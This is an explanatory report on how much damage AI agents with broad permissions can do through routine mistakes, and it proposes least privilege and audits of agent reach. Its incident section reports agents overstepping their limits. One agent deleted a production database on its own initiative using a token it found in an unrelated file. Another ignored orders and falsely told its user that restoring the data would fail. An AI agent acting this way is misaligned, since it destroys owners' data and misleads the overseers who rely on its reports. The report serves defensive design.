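# Blast radius of routine actions by AI agents with broad system permissions

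## Why a routine command is usually safer in a person's hands

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions towards a goal and carries them out using connected tools. Companies use agents to send messages, edit files, run scripts and manage the rented servers that run their software. Most of these are routine actions, meaning everyday operations that people treat as low-risk, usually with good reason. The blast radius of an action is roughly how much damage one mistake can do before something stops it. For an agent, it depends on the access its owner has given it, which often extends far beyond the task. The concern here is ordinary error, where an agent tries to do its job and gets a step wrong.

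### One command under two credentials

A storage volume is a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider, and deleting a spare one is routine housekeeping. Many companies run their system both as production, the live version that customers depend on, and as staging, a copy for testing changes. Suppose an agent tidying up staging puts the wrong disk's identifier into the delete command. If its password or key works only in staging, the worst result is the loss of a test disk, because the provider refuses any request that concerns production. If the key works across the whole account, the same mistake can delete a production disk.

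The command "Send this to the list" is similar. A draft sent to the wrong internal list embarrasses somebody, but if the sender's key can mail every customer, the same mistake is public and can't be undone. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) notes that a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail may be sent.

An agent acts through tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request that names an operation and its target, and the software around the model passes the request on. A permission is an allowed operation on a particular resource, such as writing to one repository (a store of code and its history). A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use a set of permissions, and its scope is the operations and resources it covers. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines effective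 authority as everything an agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or service within its reach. For example, an agent may have no permission to delete disks, but if it can read a file where somebody saved an administrator's key, deleting disks is part of its effective authority.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) defines blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake can reach before a person or system has to make a new authorization decision. A thousand deletions under one credential therefore fall within a single blast radius if no new authorization is required along the way. Jarmak writes that "authority, not instruction, defines blast radius". Telling the agent in its prompt to leave production alone may make a mistake rarer, but it doesn't limit what the mistake can reach.

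Parkinson and colleagues describe a realistic case in which an assistant has far more access than its task needs. A user connects a coding assistant to GitHub, a service that hosts repositories, with an older type of access token, and asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The job needs two read-only tools. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every repository the user can access. A token restricted to what the summary needs would be too narrow for the user's next request, which is to fix a failing build.

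### Least privilege as a guard against accidents

The standard remedy is least privilege, one of eight design principles for shared computer systems that Saltzer and Schroeder listed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". When setting permissions day to day, it helps to add a time limit so that the privileges last only as long as the job requires.

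Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the main effect of least privilege is to limit the damage from "an accident or error". Privileged programs also have fewer ways to interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and there are fewer programs to examine when something has gone wrong. They put accidents first even though their paper is mostly about unauthorized use and its definition of protection excludes features that only prevent mistakes. Security people now tend to discuss the principle as a defence against attackers, but using it to limit the damage from an agent's honest errors fits its original main purpose.

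"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" uses an airline as its first example. A reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for certain flights. The airline may withhold the list from the clerk so that a police request for it has to go to the right level of management. The clerk then doesn't have to judge whether the police should have the list, because the airline has already settled who decides.

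Saltzer and Schroeder allowed for some protection to come from outside the computer. "Contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" could supply part of it, and in some applications a code of ethics, or users' lack of knowledge about computers, might be enough. That was reasonable when the user was an employee. When an agent takes over an employee's access, it matters a good deal which protections came from the employee rather than the computer.

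### The limits that come with a person

At least five things keep a person's routine command low-risk, and only some of them appear in any permission setting.

The most obvious reason is narrow access. Many employees, including the airline clerk, could not delete a production disk or message every customer if they tried, because nobody has given them the means.

People are also safer because they work more slowly. Someone who deletes disks by hand does it one at a time and sees what happened to the first before reaching the fifth. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells authorization software, contrasts human actions spread over hours, days or weeks with an agent's hundreds of actions per second. Jarmak recounts a practitioner's report from spring 2026 in which an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, too fast for a colleague to notice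 and intervene.

An experienced engineer also knows which system is live, which the permissions often don't show. In the nine-second case, the same credentials reached the database and its backups, and Jarmak observes that once things went wrong, the difference between the two existed only in the operator's mental model. An agent can often infer the difference correctly from names and notes, but the storage service will carry out the deletion even if the agent is wrong.

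A person who gets a strange error, or realizes they have erased the wrong disk, will usually stop and find someone who knows more, which keeps the first mistake from leading to others. Most workplaces rely on this informal pause, but there is also a formal version, which Saltzer and Schroeder call a "prescript" in their glossary. It is a rule that a user must follow before getting access, which creates an occasion for human judgment about whether the access is necessary.

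Finally, people answer for the result. An employee about to wipe a customer's data knows they will have to explain it to a manager. Parkinson and colleagues discuss older schemes that gave employees a budget of risky access and relied on the prospect of an audit to make them use it carefully. An agent, they write, "has no fear of audit", so a system has to enforce its budget from outside. It may also be hard to find the person who should answer for an agent's actions. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (March 2026) reports that 68% of surveyed organizations could not clearly tell the activity of agents from that of people.

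None of these limits is reliable. Tired engineers type into the wrong window, some people hide a mistake instead of reporting it, and a person who launches a script loses the protection of working slowly. How much each limit contributes is also unclear. Oso's comparison of workers and agents is a vendor's argument, and Oso measured only the workers.

### Broad permissions that people leave unused

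Many people, like AI agents, hold broad permissions, but they leave most of them unused. Limited access therefore doesn't explain why routine commands are usually safer in their hands.

Parkinson and colleagues support the general point with two figures: identities in one vendor's analysis used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged. Both figures are weaker evidence about people than they first appear.

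The 1% comes from a blog post by Microsoft (2023) summarizing its *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* (2023), which draws on more than 500 risk assessments. Microsoft was selling a product that finds and removes unused permissions. "Identities" includes the accounts of apps, virtual machines and scripts, which outnumbered human accounts ten to one. Over 60% of all identities had used no permissions in the previous 90 days, so abandoned accounts make up much of the gap. More than half were "super admins", with every permission on every resource. Microsoft counted over 40,000 permissions across the main cloud platforms, so an account that holds all of them would have to use 400 different ones to reach 1%.

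People also leave most of their permissions unused. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* covers 209 million identities, 34.5 million of them human. In 2023 these identities used 2% of their permissions. Machine accounts used 3% of theirs, and people used a slightly smaller share.

The 99.8% figure needs more correction. It comes from *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022), which covers 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories. A workflow is an automated routine triggered by an event in a repository, such as a set of tests that runs whenever a developer submits code. By default, GitHub gave each workflow a token that could read and write. A developer could change this by adding a field to the workflow's file, but only 900 files, or 0.2%, had the field. Koishybayev and colleagues call the other 99.8% over-privileged.

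The 99.8% therefore counts workflows whose files left the default permissions unchanged. The researchers did not check which workflows needed write access. Some probably did, since the sample was chosen from repositories where GitHub's automation account had been active. A repository's owner could also have restricted the token in the settings, which would not show up in the workflow files. There had also been little time to change anything, because GitHub (2021) announced the controls in April 2021 and the search for repositories ended that July. GitHub (2023) later made read-only the default for new organizations and new personal repositories, but did not change existing ones. The 99.8% is best read as a historical figure, and as evidence that people rarely restrict permissions that are broad by default.

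Better evidence on people comes from a study by Oso and the data-security company Cyera, covering 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that 96% of permissions went unused over 90 days, mostly because people never opened the application. In most applications, only 4% of workers took any action, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. These figures don't quite fit together, because 17% of 4% is less than 1%, while the title implies that 4% of permissions were used. The 96% may count idle workers rather than idle permissions. The 17% is more useful for judging someone at work, but it overstates use, because Oso counts a permission to read documents as fully used once the worker has opened a single document. Workers touched 9% of the records they could reach, and 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive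 data.

Both companies sell access controls, and their sample consists of firms that already pay for such tools. But their results point in the same direction as Microsoft's data. A good part of the safety of routine work comes from people not using all the permissions they have. Cyera calls human behaviour a "natural ceiling" on those permissions.

Another reason permissions go unused in scripts is that the code is fixed. A workflow that only runs tests will keep doing only that, whatever its token allows, until somebody edits it. Wei and Xiong argue that access control has always relied on trusted code to fix the set of requests in advance. An agent chooses its requests as it works, and what it needs depends on a plan it has not yet made. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, makes a similar criticism of identity systems, which were designed for people with stable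 roles and fairly predictable patterns of access.

Cyera goes further and predicts that an agent which inherits an employee's account will use all of its permissions. This seems too strong, because Cyera's data contain no agents and an agent that is summarizing issues has no reason to open the payroll. There is still reason to worry, because an agent that takes a wrong step can use permissions the employee never touched, without the habit, hesitation and fear of the consequences that held the employee back. An administrator can remove unused permissions, but it is much less clear that permissions can be written to slow an agent down, show it which database is live, make it stop after an error or give it a reason to care about the outcome.

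## What recorded accidents show about access and error

The nine-second deletion that Jarmak recounts happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car-rental firms. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent erased the company's production database with a single request. PocketOS's founder and Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, have both published accounts of the accident.

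### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the account that Jer Crane, the founder, posted on X the day after the incident, while the data were still missing. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, it hit a credential mismatch, roughly a login that didn't fit the system. Without being asked, it deleted a storage volume to fix the problem. An employee who got the same error might well have stopped to ask a colleague, but nothing made the agent stop.

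To delete the volume, the agent needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send requests to Railway. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing custom domains, the web addresses at which customers reach a service. Nothing at this step limited which files the agent could read.

According to Crane, the token worked for every operation in Railway's API, including deleting volumes, and Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created it. He writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known. If the token had covered only managing domains, Railway would have refused the deletion request.

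Instead, the agent sent one deletion command containing a volume's identifier. When Crane asked for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. If that account is accurate, the agent didn't know which disk was live, as an engineer would have. Railway's API required no confirmation and gave no warning that the volume held production data, so it didn't catch the mistake.

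The deletion also took effect immediately. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's published reply by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, says that the company's dashboard gave people 48 hours to undo the same deletion. Requests through the API had no such delay, so the safeguard covered only the route people normally used.

The command appears to have deleted the backups as well. Crane found that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, and the newest copy he could restore was three months old. The missing safeguard at this last step was a usable copy that the same command could not affect.

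On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane had not run the command, but he had to answer for it, and he spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the data on Sunday.

### Where the founder and Railway disagree

The two sides agree about the agent's actions up to the deletion. They disagree about the token, the backups and how long recovery took.

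Crane wrote that nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, that this one had the broadest scope available, and that Railway's setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both are partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes are limited by where they work, and he mentions finer permissions only for third-party apps. A token confined to PocketOS's production environment could have managed the domains there, but it seems it could also have deleted the production volume.

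Crane and Cooper also describe the agent's access differently. When critics on social media suggested that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (Information Age). Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, told ABC News that the customer's AI had been "granted a fully permission API token" (Mason Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane's wording is closer to what happened, but the difference hardly matters to somebody setting permissions, because the agent could read the file and the key in it worked.

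Crane cited Railway's documentation, which says that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab says that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. A recent copy must have survived, since the data came back, but neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper says which copy Railway used. Crane's complaint is still reasonable, because from Friday to Sunday he could find nothing newer than three months old, and a company can't plan its recovery around a copy it can't see or restore.

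In the post, Crane complains of waiting more than 30 hours without an answer about recovery. Cooper says his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, and Crane later said much the same. Both can be true if the technical work took half an hour and reaching the right person took more than a day. The post is not entirely clear on this point, since Crane quotes a reply from Cooper but later objects that Cooper had not personally responded in public.

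The agent's written "confession", the best-known part of the story, lists the safety rules it broke, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. A language model asked to explain an earlier action produces a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises readers to be skeptical of details that come from the chatbot. The rule the agent quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, so deleting a cloud disk clearly violated the rule's spirit but not its wording. Even without the confession, the deletion is enough to support Crane's conclusion that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

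### Other accidents with agents

Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using an agent from the coding platform Replit when it erased another live database in July 2025. The agent estimated that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025). It had enough access to delete the database, and Lemkin complained that it ignored all orders. It then told him, wrongly, that restoring an earlier version would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand, but he might have given up if he had believed the agent.

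Summer Yue, who works at Meta, had told an agent with access to her inbox to ask before acting. According to *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), a post on the blog gu-log, the instruction disappeared when the software condensed a long conversation to save space, and the agent then deleted her messages in bulk. The post gives the case one sentence and doesn't mention whether Yue recovered her mail. As described, the restriction existed only in the conversation, so the agent still had permission to delete mail after the instruction was lost.

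Broad access can also let an agent move far more money than its task requires. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study published by Cyera (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), recounts a complaint about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A user asked it to close one position on a cryptocurrency exchange. The agent wrote and ran code that moved about 1,446 USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar, into the user's futures trading account, nearly emptying the available balance of the account it came from. The harm may have been slight because the money stayed in the user's accounts, but the access the agent used to close one position also let it make this much larger transfer.

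The evidence for a larger loss is weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, published in September 2026, reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent evidently had permission to delete files throughout the project. The claim comes from a Reddit post that is no longer up, so it is hard to check how much the developer permanently lost.

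In the most disputed case, a system at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, went down for 13 hours in December 2025. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* relays a Financial Times report in which anonymous employees blamed Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, saying it ran into a problem and chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve a change, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected.

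Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. The company argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second such outage "entirely false". Amazon does not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and after the incident it required peer review for production access. Both sides therefore accept that access was too broad and disagree mainly over whether to call the result an AI accident.

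Docker, which sells software for isolating agents, gives a much more detailed account of the Kiro incident. It quotes the exact request the engineer supposedly typed, but gives no source for it. It also says that no two-person rule applied, without mentioning that Kiro normally needed approval. Docker also blames AI-written code for failures of Amazon's shop in March 2026. In a second rebuttal, Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and that AI was not the cause. Amazon says its systems let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have", which is a blast radius problem whether a person or an AI made the error.

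### Two people with broad access

Amazon argued that a person could have done the same, and there are recorded cases of people doing so. Two of the best known date from early 2017, and in both the operator published its own report.

The first happened at GitLab, which hosts code repositories. On the evening of 31 January, its database was overloaded. GitLab kept a primary copy, which served users, and a secondary copy to take over if the primary failed. The secondary had fallen too far behind to catch up, so an engineer had to empty its data directory and copy everything across again. The copying program hung without a useful message. After several attempted fixes, an engineer went to empty the directory again but ran the command on the primary by mistake. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) records that the engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second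 or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

The engineers looked for the backups. The daily backup had been failing because it used the wrong version of a program, and the mail system had rejected the warning emails. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots, which are copies of a disk at one moment, for its database servers. The engineers recovered most of the data from a snapshot that one of them had made about six hours earlier, to put fresh data into staging for a test. Restoring it took most of a day. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

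Four weeks later, an engineer on the team that runs S3, Amazon's storage service, was investigating slow billing software. Following an established procedure, the engineer ran a command to remove a few servers but entered one input incorrectly. According to Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the command removed too many servers, including some that supported two other parts of S3, one that tracks every stored object in the region and one that finds space for new objects. Both needed a complete restart, which Amazon had not done in its larger regions for many years.

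S3 took more than four hours to return to normal. Slack and Trello were among the products affected, according to Rachel King's *Here's Why Amazon's Cloud Suffered a Meltdown This Week* (2017). Amazon couldn't update its service status page for the first two hours because the update tool depended on S3.

### Access and the kind of actor

GitLab lost data even though its engineer had most of the human restraints that agents lack. The engineer knew the difference between the two databases, noticed the mistake almost at once, stopped, asked for help and answered for it afterwards. The computer ran the deletion command as fast as it would have for an agent, so the nine-second deletion in the PocketOS case is less distinctive than the headlines suggest.

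This is good evidence that access largely determines how bad a mistake can get. A person with the PocketOS token who copied the wrong identifier into the same command would have deleted the same disk. The database specialist Steve Jones takes this view of the PocketOS case in Voice of the DBA's *Limit the Blast Radius*. He writes that people at both companies had left a hole in the system that let the agent make a familiar human mistake, deleting without checking first. He recommends separate roles and rights for agents, for the same reason companies already separate them for staff.

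Both engineers were carrying out an operation their work required but got the target or the quantity wrong, whereas the agent at PocketOS chose an operation nobody had requested and then searched for a key that would let it go ahead. People also borrow keys and improvise, but neither 2017 report describes an engineer doing so. Abdelwahab thinks such behaviour is typical of agents. He believes they act on an interpretation of the task that can drift, and tend to keep going after a mistake when a person would stop. Railway has an obvious interest in stressing the agent's part, and GitLab's engineers also tried one fix after another before somebody ran the wrong command, but the errors in these cases did begin differently.

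The agent's error looks easier to contain through least privilege than the engineers' errors. No task in staging required the power to delete a production disk, so removing that power would not have disrupted PocketOS's work that day. GitLab's engineer, however, needed the ability to empty a database directory, and Amazon's needed the ability to remove servers. Narrower permissions might have separated access to GitLab's primary and secondary databases, but the engineers were working on both that evening because they also had to change settings on the primary.

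Both companies mainly added safeguards rather than taking permissions away. Amazon concluded that its tool "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly", so it slowed the tool down and stopped it from taking any part of the system below the minimum capacity that part needs to run. GitLab set out to make it more obvious which machine an engineer was using and to improve recovery. It decided against blocking particular commands, reasoning that this would protect against one kind of accident and leave many other ways to lose data.

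### How far the accident record can be trusted

All of these cases are a small and unusual selection. People post about a deleted company database because it is shocking, and journalists choose the most shocking posts. Nobody has a reason to write about an agent that deletes the right test disk a thousand times. The two human accidents are also famous, so they show what can happen when people have broad access, but not how often it happens.

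The sources also differ in quality. GitLab and Amazon wrote their 2017 reports after investigating their own systems, and both admitted embarrassing faults. Crane wrote as an angry customer in the middle of an emergency, and he was partly wrong about the backups. Early accounts like his tend to keep circulating after they are corrected. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, notes the recovery in its own entry on PocketOS, but it also keeps a copy of Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which gives the wrong date and describes the company rebuilding its records by hand from a three-month-old backup. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* still lists "significant data loss".

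Cyera's collection is the largest attempt to look beyond individual cases. Halamish and Tokarev started with 7,246 public records dated between September 2023 and May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, safety research, the security press and online discussions. Cyera also mentions GitHub issues, where users report software faults. The researchers used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, pick out the relevant cases and sort them into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases that they call verified, including 188 accidents, which involved no outside attacker.

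Halamish and Tokarev don't explain what verification required. The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 and match neither total. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but they don't mention it. They describe the 188 in one place as cases without an attacker and in another as cases that affected production. They also list three separate incidents in which an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000. Three identical bills are unlikely, so the collection may include retellings of the same incident.

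The collection is also broader than its title suggests. It includes robotaxis that froze and stranded their passengers, and a retailer's chatbot whose customer records were publicly accessible. Neither involves an agent misusing a company's credentials. Where outsiders can check a case, the results raise doubts about the collection's accuracy. Halamish and Tokarev write that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, but a month earlier Abdelwahab had reported that the customer had everything back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete. Cyera also benefits commercially from a growing category of accidents.

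Deletions account for 65 of the 137 incidents with real-world damage, more than any other group, so the PocketOS case is not an isolated one. But deletions are easy to notice and to describe in a post. Halamish and Tokarev think companies conceal many leaks of secrets, or never discover them, which would make the published mix of accidents misleading.

They also report a steep rise, from 27 cases between January and November 2025 to many more from December on, which they connect with the spread of coding agents in companies. Wider use and greater press interest would both increase the number of recorded accidents, even if each run had become safer. Turning the 188 cases into a rate would require knowing how many times agents had done comparable work. The rate would be about one accident in 5,300 runs if there had been one million runs, and about one in 5.3 million if there had been one billion.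 Unreported accidents would raise either rate by an unknown amount. Nobody has published such a count for agents, or for engineers doing the same jobs with the same access.

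## Measuring what an agent can reach before it runs

Nobody can yet say how often an agent will make a damaging mistake, but a company can work out in advance what a mistake could affect. It first lists every route through which the agent can act and the specific operations each route allows on specific resources. It then marks which operations change something and which of those changes are irreversible, and checks what each routine command would do if the agent ran it on the wrong target. Combined with a guess at the error rate, this list gives a rough estimate of expected loss.

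### Listing the routes

The agent's tools are the easiest place to begin, because the software around the model already has a description of each one. A tool that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) needs special care because that one tool can do whatever the account it runs under can do. An agent with a shell and a developer's account has access to the developer's files, programs and saved logins.

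The next things to check are the credentials that the owner deliberately gave the agent. The scope of each should be checked with the service that issued it, since a token's name or original purpose may be misleading. PocketOS had created its Railway token to manage domains, but the token could also delete disks.

The agent may also be able to read files that hold other credentials, such as configuration files, old scripts and command histories. For example, according to the instructions for GitHub's MCP Server, a program that offers GitHub's functions to agents as tools, some applications need a GitHub token written directly into a configuration file. Everything such a token can do belongs on the list.

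Network routes matter because a list of passwords and keys would miss some of what an agent can reach. Some internal services accept requests from any machine on the company's network without a password. On many rented servers, a program can also get the server's own cloud credentials from an address inside the machine.

The hardest entries to list are services that act for the agent. In Jarmak's example, an agent that can't delete a backup directly might still take on a backup administrator's role, edit the policy that controls deletion, fetch a stored administrator's token, or ask an unrestricted helper service to do the job. The list therefore has to include every resource the agent can reach indirectly. Automatic deployment is a common way for this to happen. If a workflow puts every accepted code change live, an agent with permission to change the code can also change production.

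Some tools contain their own credentials, and some services use their wider powers on behalf of whoever asks. Either can let an agent do things that don't appear in the record of its granted permissions. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it difficult to count everything an agent can reach, and they treat a sound method of counting as an open research question.

### Turning routes into operations and resources

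Each entry in the list needs to pair one operation with one resource, such as reading the issues in repository A, because "access to GitHub" is too vague to judge. The GitHub assistant that Parkinson and colleagues describe shows how quickly the number of pairs grows.

Summarizing one repository's issues takes two tool-repository pairs, one for each read-only tool the task needs. The assistant's older "classic" token gives it about 40 tools in every repository, 16 of which can write. In the paper's later worked example, the user has 50 repositories, 48 of them private. If every tool worked on every repository, the assistant would hold 40 × 50 = 2,000 pairs, 800 of them with write access, though the task requires none. The true total is probably lower, because some tools don't act on a repository.

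The excess comes more from the extra repositories than from the extra tools. Limiting the agent to the one repository with all 40 tools would leave 40 pairs, while limiting it to the two tools across all 50 repositories would leave 100. Limiting the tools also wouldn't change the token's permissions, so an agent that could read the token and run its own commands could still use the rest of the token's scope.

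For the same reason, the number of visible tools is an imperfect guide. GitHub (2026) announced that its server reads the scopes of a classic token and hides the tools that the token can't use. The visible list is therefore a useful hint about what the token allows, but it doesn't change with the task. The newer fine-grained tokens can come much closer to the two pairs. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, their creator can limit them to named repositories and specific permissions.

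The permissions an agent needs are harder to list in advance than the ones it holds. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to comment on GitLab issue 745 saying that the work is finished. The agent has to open that issue and write in its comment box, and it should have no access to anything else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. The next request, to summarize the same issue, requires no write access. A reviewer can't foresee every request, but can at least compare the pairs an agent holds with the requests people made of it over the past month.

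### Marking what changes and what nobody can undo

Platforms already sort operations by power. GitHub ranks repository roles from Read through Triage, Write and Maintain to Admin. Amazon Web Services classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, but acknowledge that the absolute values are arbitrary. Administrative operations deserve attention first, because an agent that can change permissions can expand its own access.

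These weights leave out confidentiality. Reading a file changes nothing, but Jarmak points out that an agent's output may expose anything the agent can read. Reads of sensitive data therefore need a separate mark.

Whether somebody can undo a change depends on how it was made as well as what it was. Railway's undo period, for example, covered changes made through the dashboard but not through the API. A useful entry names the means of recovery, how long recovery takes, and whether the agent could also destroy the means of recovery. On GitHub, the owner can restore an earlier version of an edited file, but deleting a mistaken comment doesn't recall the notification emails.

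Irreversible actions seem to be a small share of the total. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, an agent that makes 2,000 calls a day would take 16 irreversible actions. The estimate is uncertain because Anthropic looked at each call in isolation, and a single call rarely shows whether a backup exists. Some of the calls may also have been simulations, and long coding jobs with many small edits are overrepresented.

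*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) reports a broader measure. In two public collections of agent test runs, about 22% of tool calls had an external effect, such as a payment, an update or a sent message. The two percentages don't conflict, because people can reverse many of these effects and test tasks differ from ordinary traffic.

It is tempting to reduce all these marks to one number. *Bounded Agents* (2026) rates each resource from 0 to 1 on how many people and systems it affects (its scope), how irreversible the damage would be, and how sensitive the data are:

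score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

Sending external email scores 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78, a calendar entry scores 0.14, and a production database scores 0.88. The ratings are illustrative and reasonable for deciding what to review first. They would be badly misleading as a measure of loss, because the database scores only about six times as high as the calendar entry, and losing the database could easily do thousands of times as much damage. The database also gets the same score whether the agent can only read it or can delete it.

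### Aiming each command at the wrong target

A command sent to the wrong target can affect any resource that the agent's credential lets that command act on. If the agent can comment on issues in 50 repositories, a comment meant for a private repository can end up in a public one. If it can delete any disk in the account, it could delete any of them by mistake, however clearly they are named. The reviewer should also ask about wrong amounts, since the engineer in the S3 outage ran the right command but removed too many servers.

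What an agent can reach should be recorded in writing so that people can compare one version of the agent with the next. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard form that covers each tool's side effects, the scope of credentials, the network boundary and the steps that need approval. Reviewers can mark a field as unknown, which is better than leaving it out. To test the form, Dutta and Moharir described 13 open-source agents and then made 33 changes to the descriptions, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their comparison program identified the type of change correctly every time. This tested only the program, because all the changes were in the records. If an administrator widens a role and nobody updates the form, the program can't detect the change.

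The form also produces a risk score, which separates the agents poorly. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with powerful tools, and Dutta and Moharir would examine that group first. But only one agent scored High, and the other 12 scored in the band below.

Because a written record can be wrong, Jarmak recommends testing it against the real systems. The tester tries a forbidden change with the agent's everyday identity and checks that the system refuses. If the agent gets wider access for approved work, the tester checks that the approved action succeeds and that related destructive actions still fail. A throwaway disk in the production account is a safe target, since the test will delete it if the restriction fails. The result holds only for the configuration tested, so the tests need repeating after any change to a role, scope or tool.

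### Worst-case loss and expected loss

The finished list supports two different estimates. The worst-case loss is the most that one mistake could cost before a new authorization decision, and it depends on reach and on the means of recovery. The expected loss also depends on how often mistakes happen:

expected loss per day = actions per day × error rate × average loss per error

In an invented example, a person makes 20 changes a day to a company's data stores and an agent makes 2,000. Each gets 1 change in 1,000 wrong, so the person averages one error every 50 days and the agent averages two a day. With narrow access, an error can only damage a test store, which costs 500 dollars to rebuild. With broad access, an error is equally likely to damage any of 40 stores. Losing one of the four live stores costs 100,000 dollars, and losing one of the other 36 costs 500. The average error then costs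 (4 × 100,000 + 36 × 500) / 40 = 10,450 dollars.

| Who and what access | Errors per day | Average loss per error | Expected loss per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, narrow | 0.02 | $500 | $10 |
| Person, broad | 0.02 | $10,450 | $209 |
| Agent, narrow | 2 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Agent, broad | 2 | $10,450 | $20,900 |

The agent with broad access costs 2,090 times as much as the person with narrow access, a factor of 20.9 for reach multiplied by 100 for volume. Narrowing the agent's access removes only the reach factor, so the narrow agent still costs almost five times as much per day as the person with broad access. The company would have to make the narrow agent's errors 100 times rarer or 100 times cheaper, or have it make fewer changes, to bring its daily cost down to the person's 10 dollars.

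Broad access can look harmless when a person has it, perhaps because the person so rarely does serious damage. One error in ten hits a live store, so the person destroys one about every 500 working days, and many people would change jobs before then. The agent, with the same access and the same care, would destroy one about every five days.

With broad access, a single wrong change costs at most 100,000 dollars, whoever makes it. But if the agent writes a script that repeats the change on all 40 stores, and nothing requires a new authorization along the way, the worst-case loss is 418,000 dollars. With narrow access, the worst-case loss is 500 dollars. A company that would not survive losing its live stores should care about the worst case even if the expected loss looks affordable.

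Some methods use a figure between the average and the worst case. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler assign each action the 95th percentile of its loss after recovery, a level that the loss exceeds only one time in 20. In their simulation of purchasing agents, the company loses 25% of a bad purchase on average after recovery, but the 95th-percentile loss is 52%.

A percentile works less well for rare disasters. In the invented example, 999 changes in 1,000 cost nothing, so the 95th-percentile loss for a single change is zero. Over a whole day, the agent with broad access has about an 18% chance of hitting at least one live store, and the 95th-percentile loss is just over 100,000 dollars. The percentile therefore has to cover a period long enough for errors to show up.

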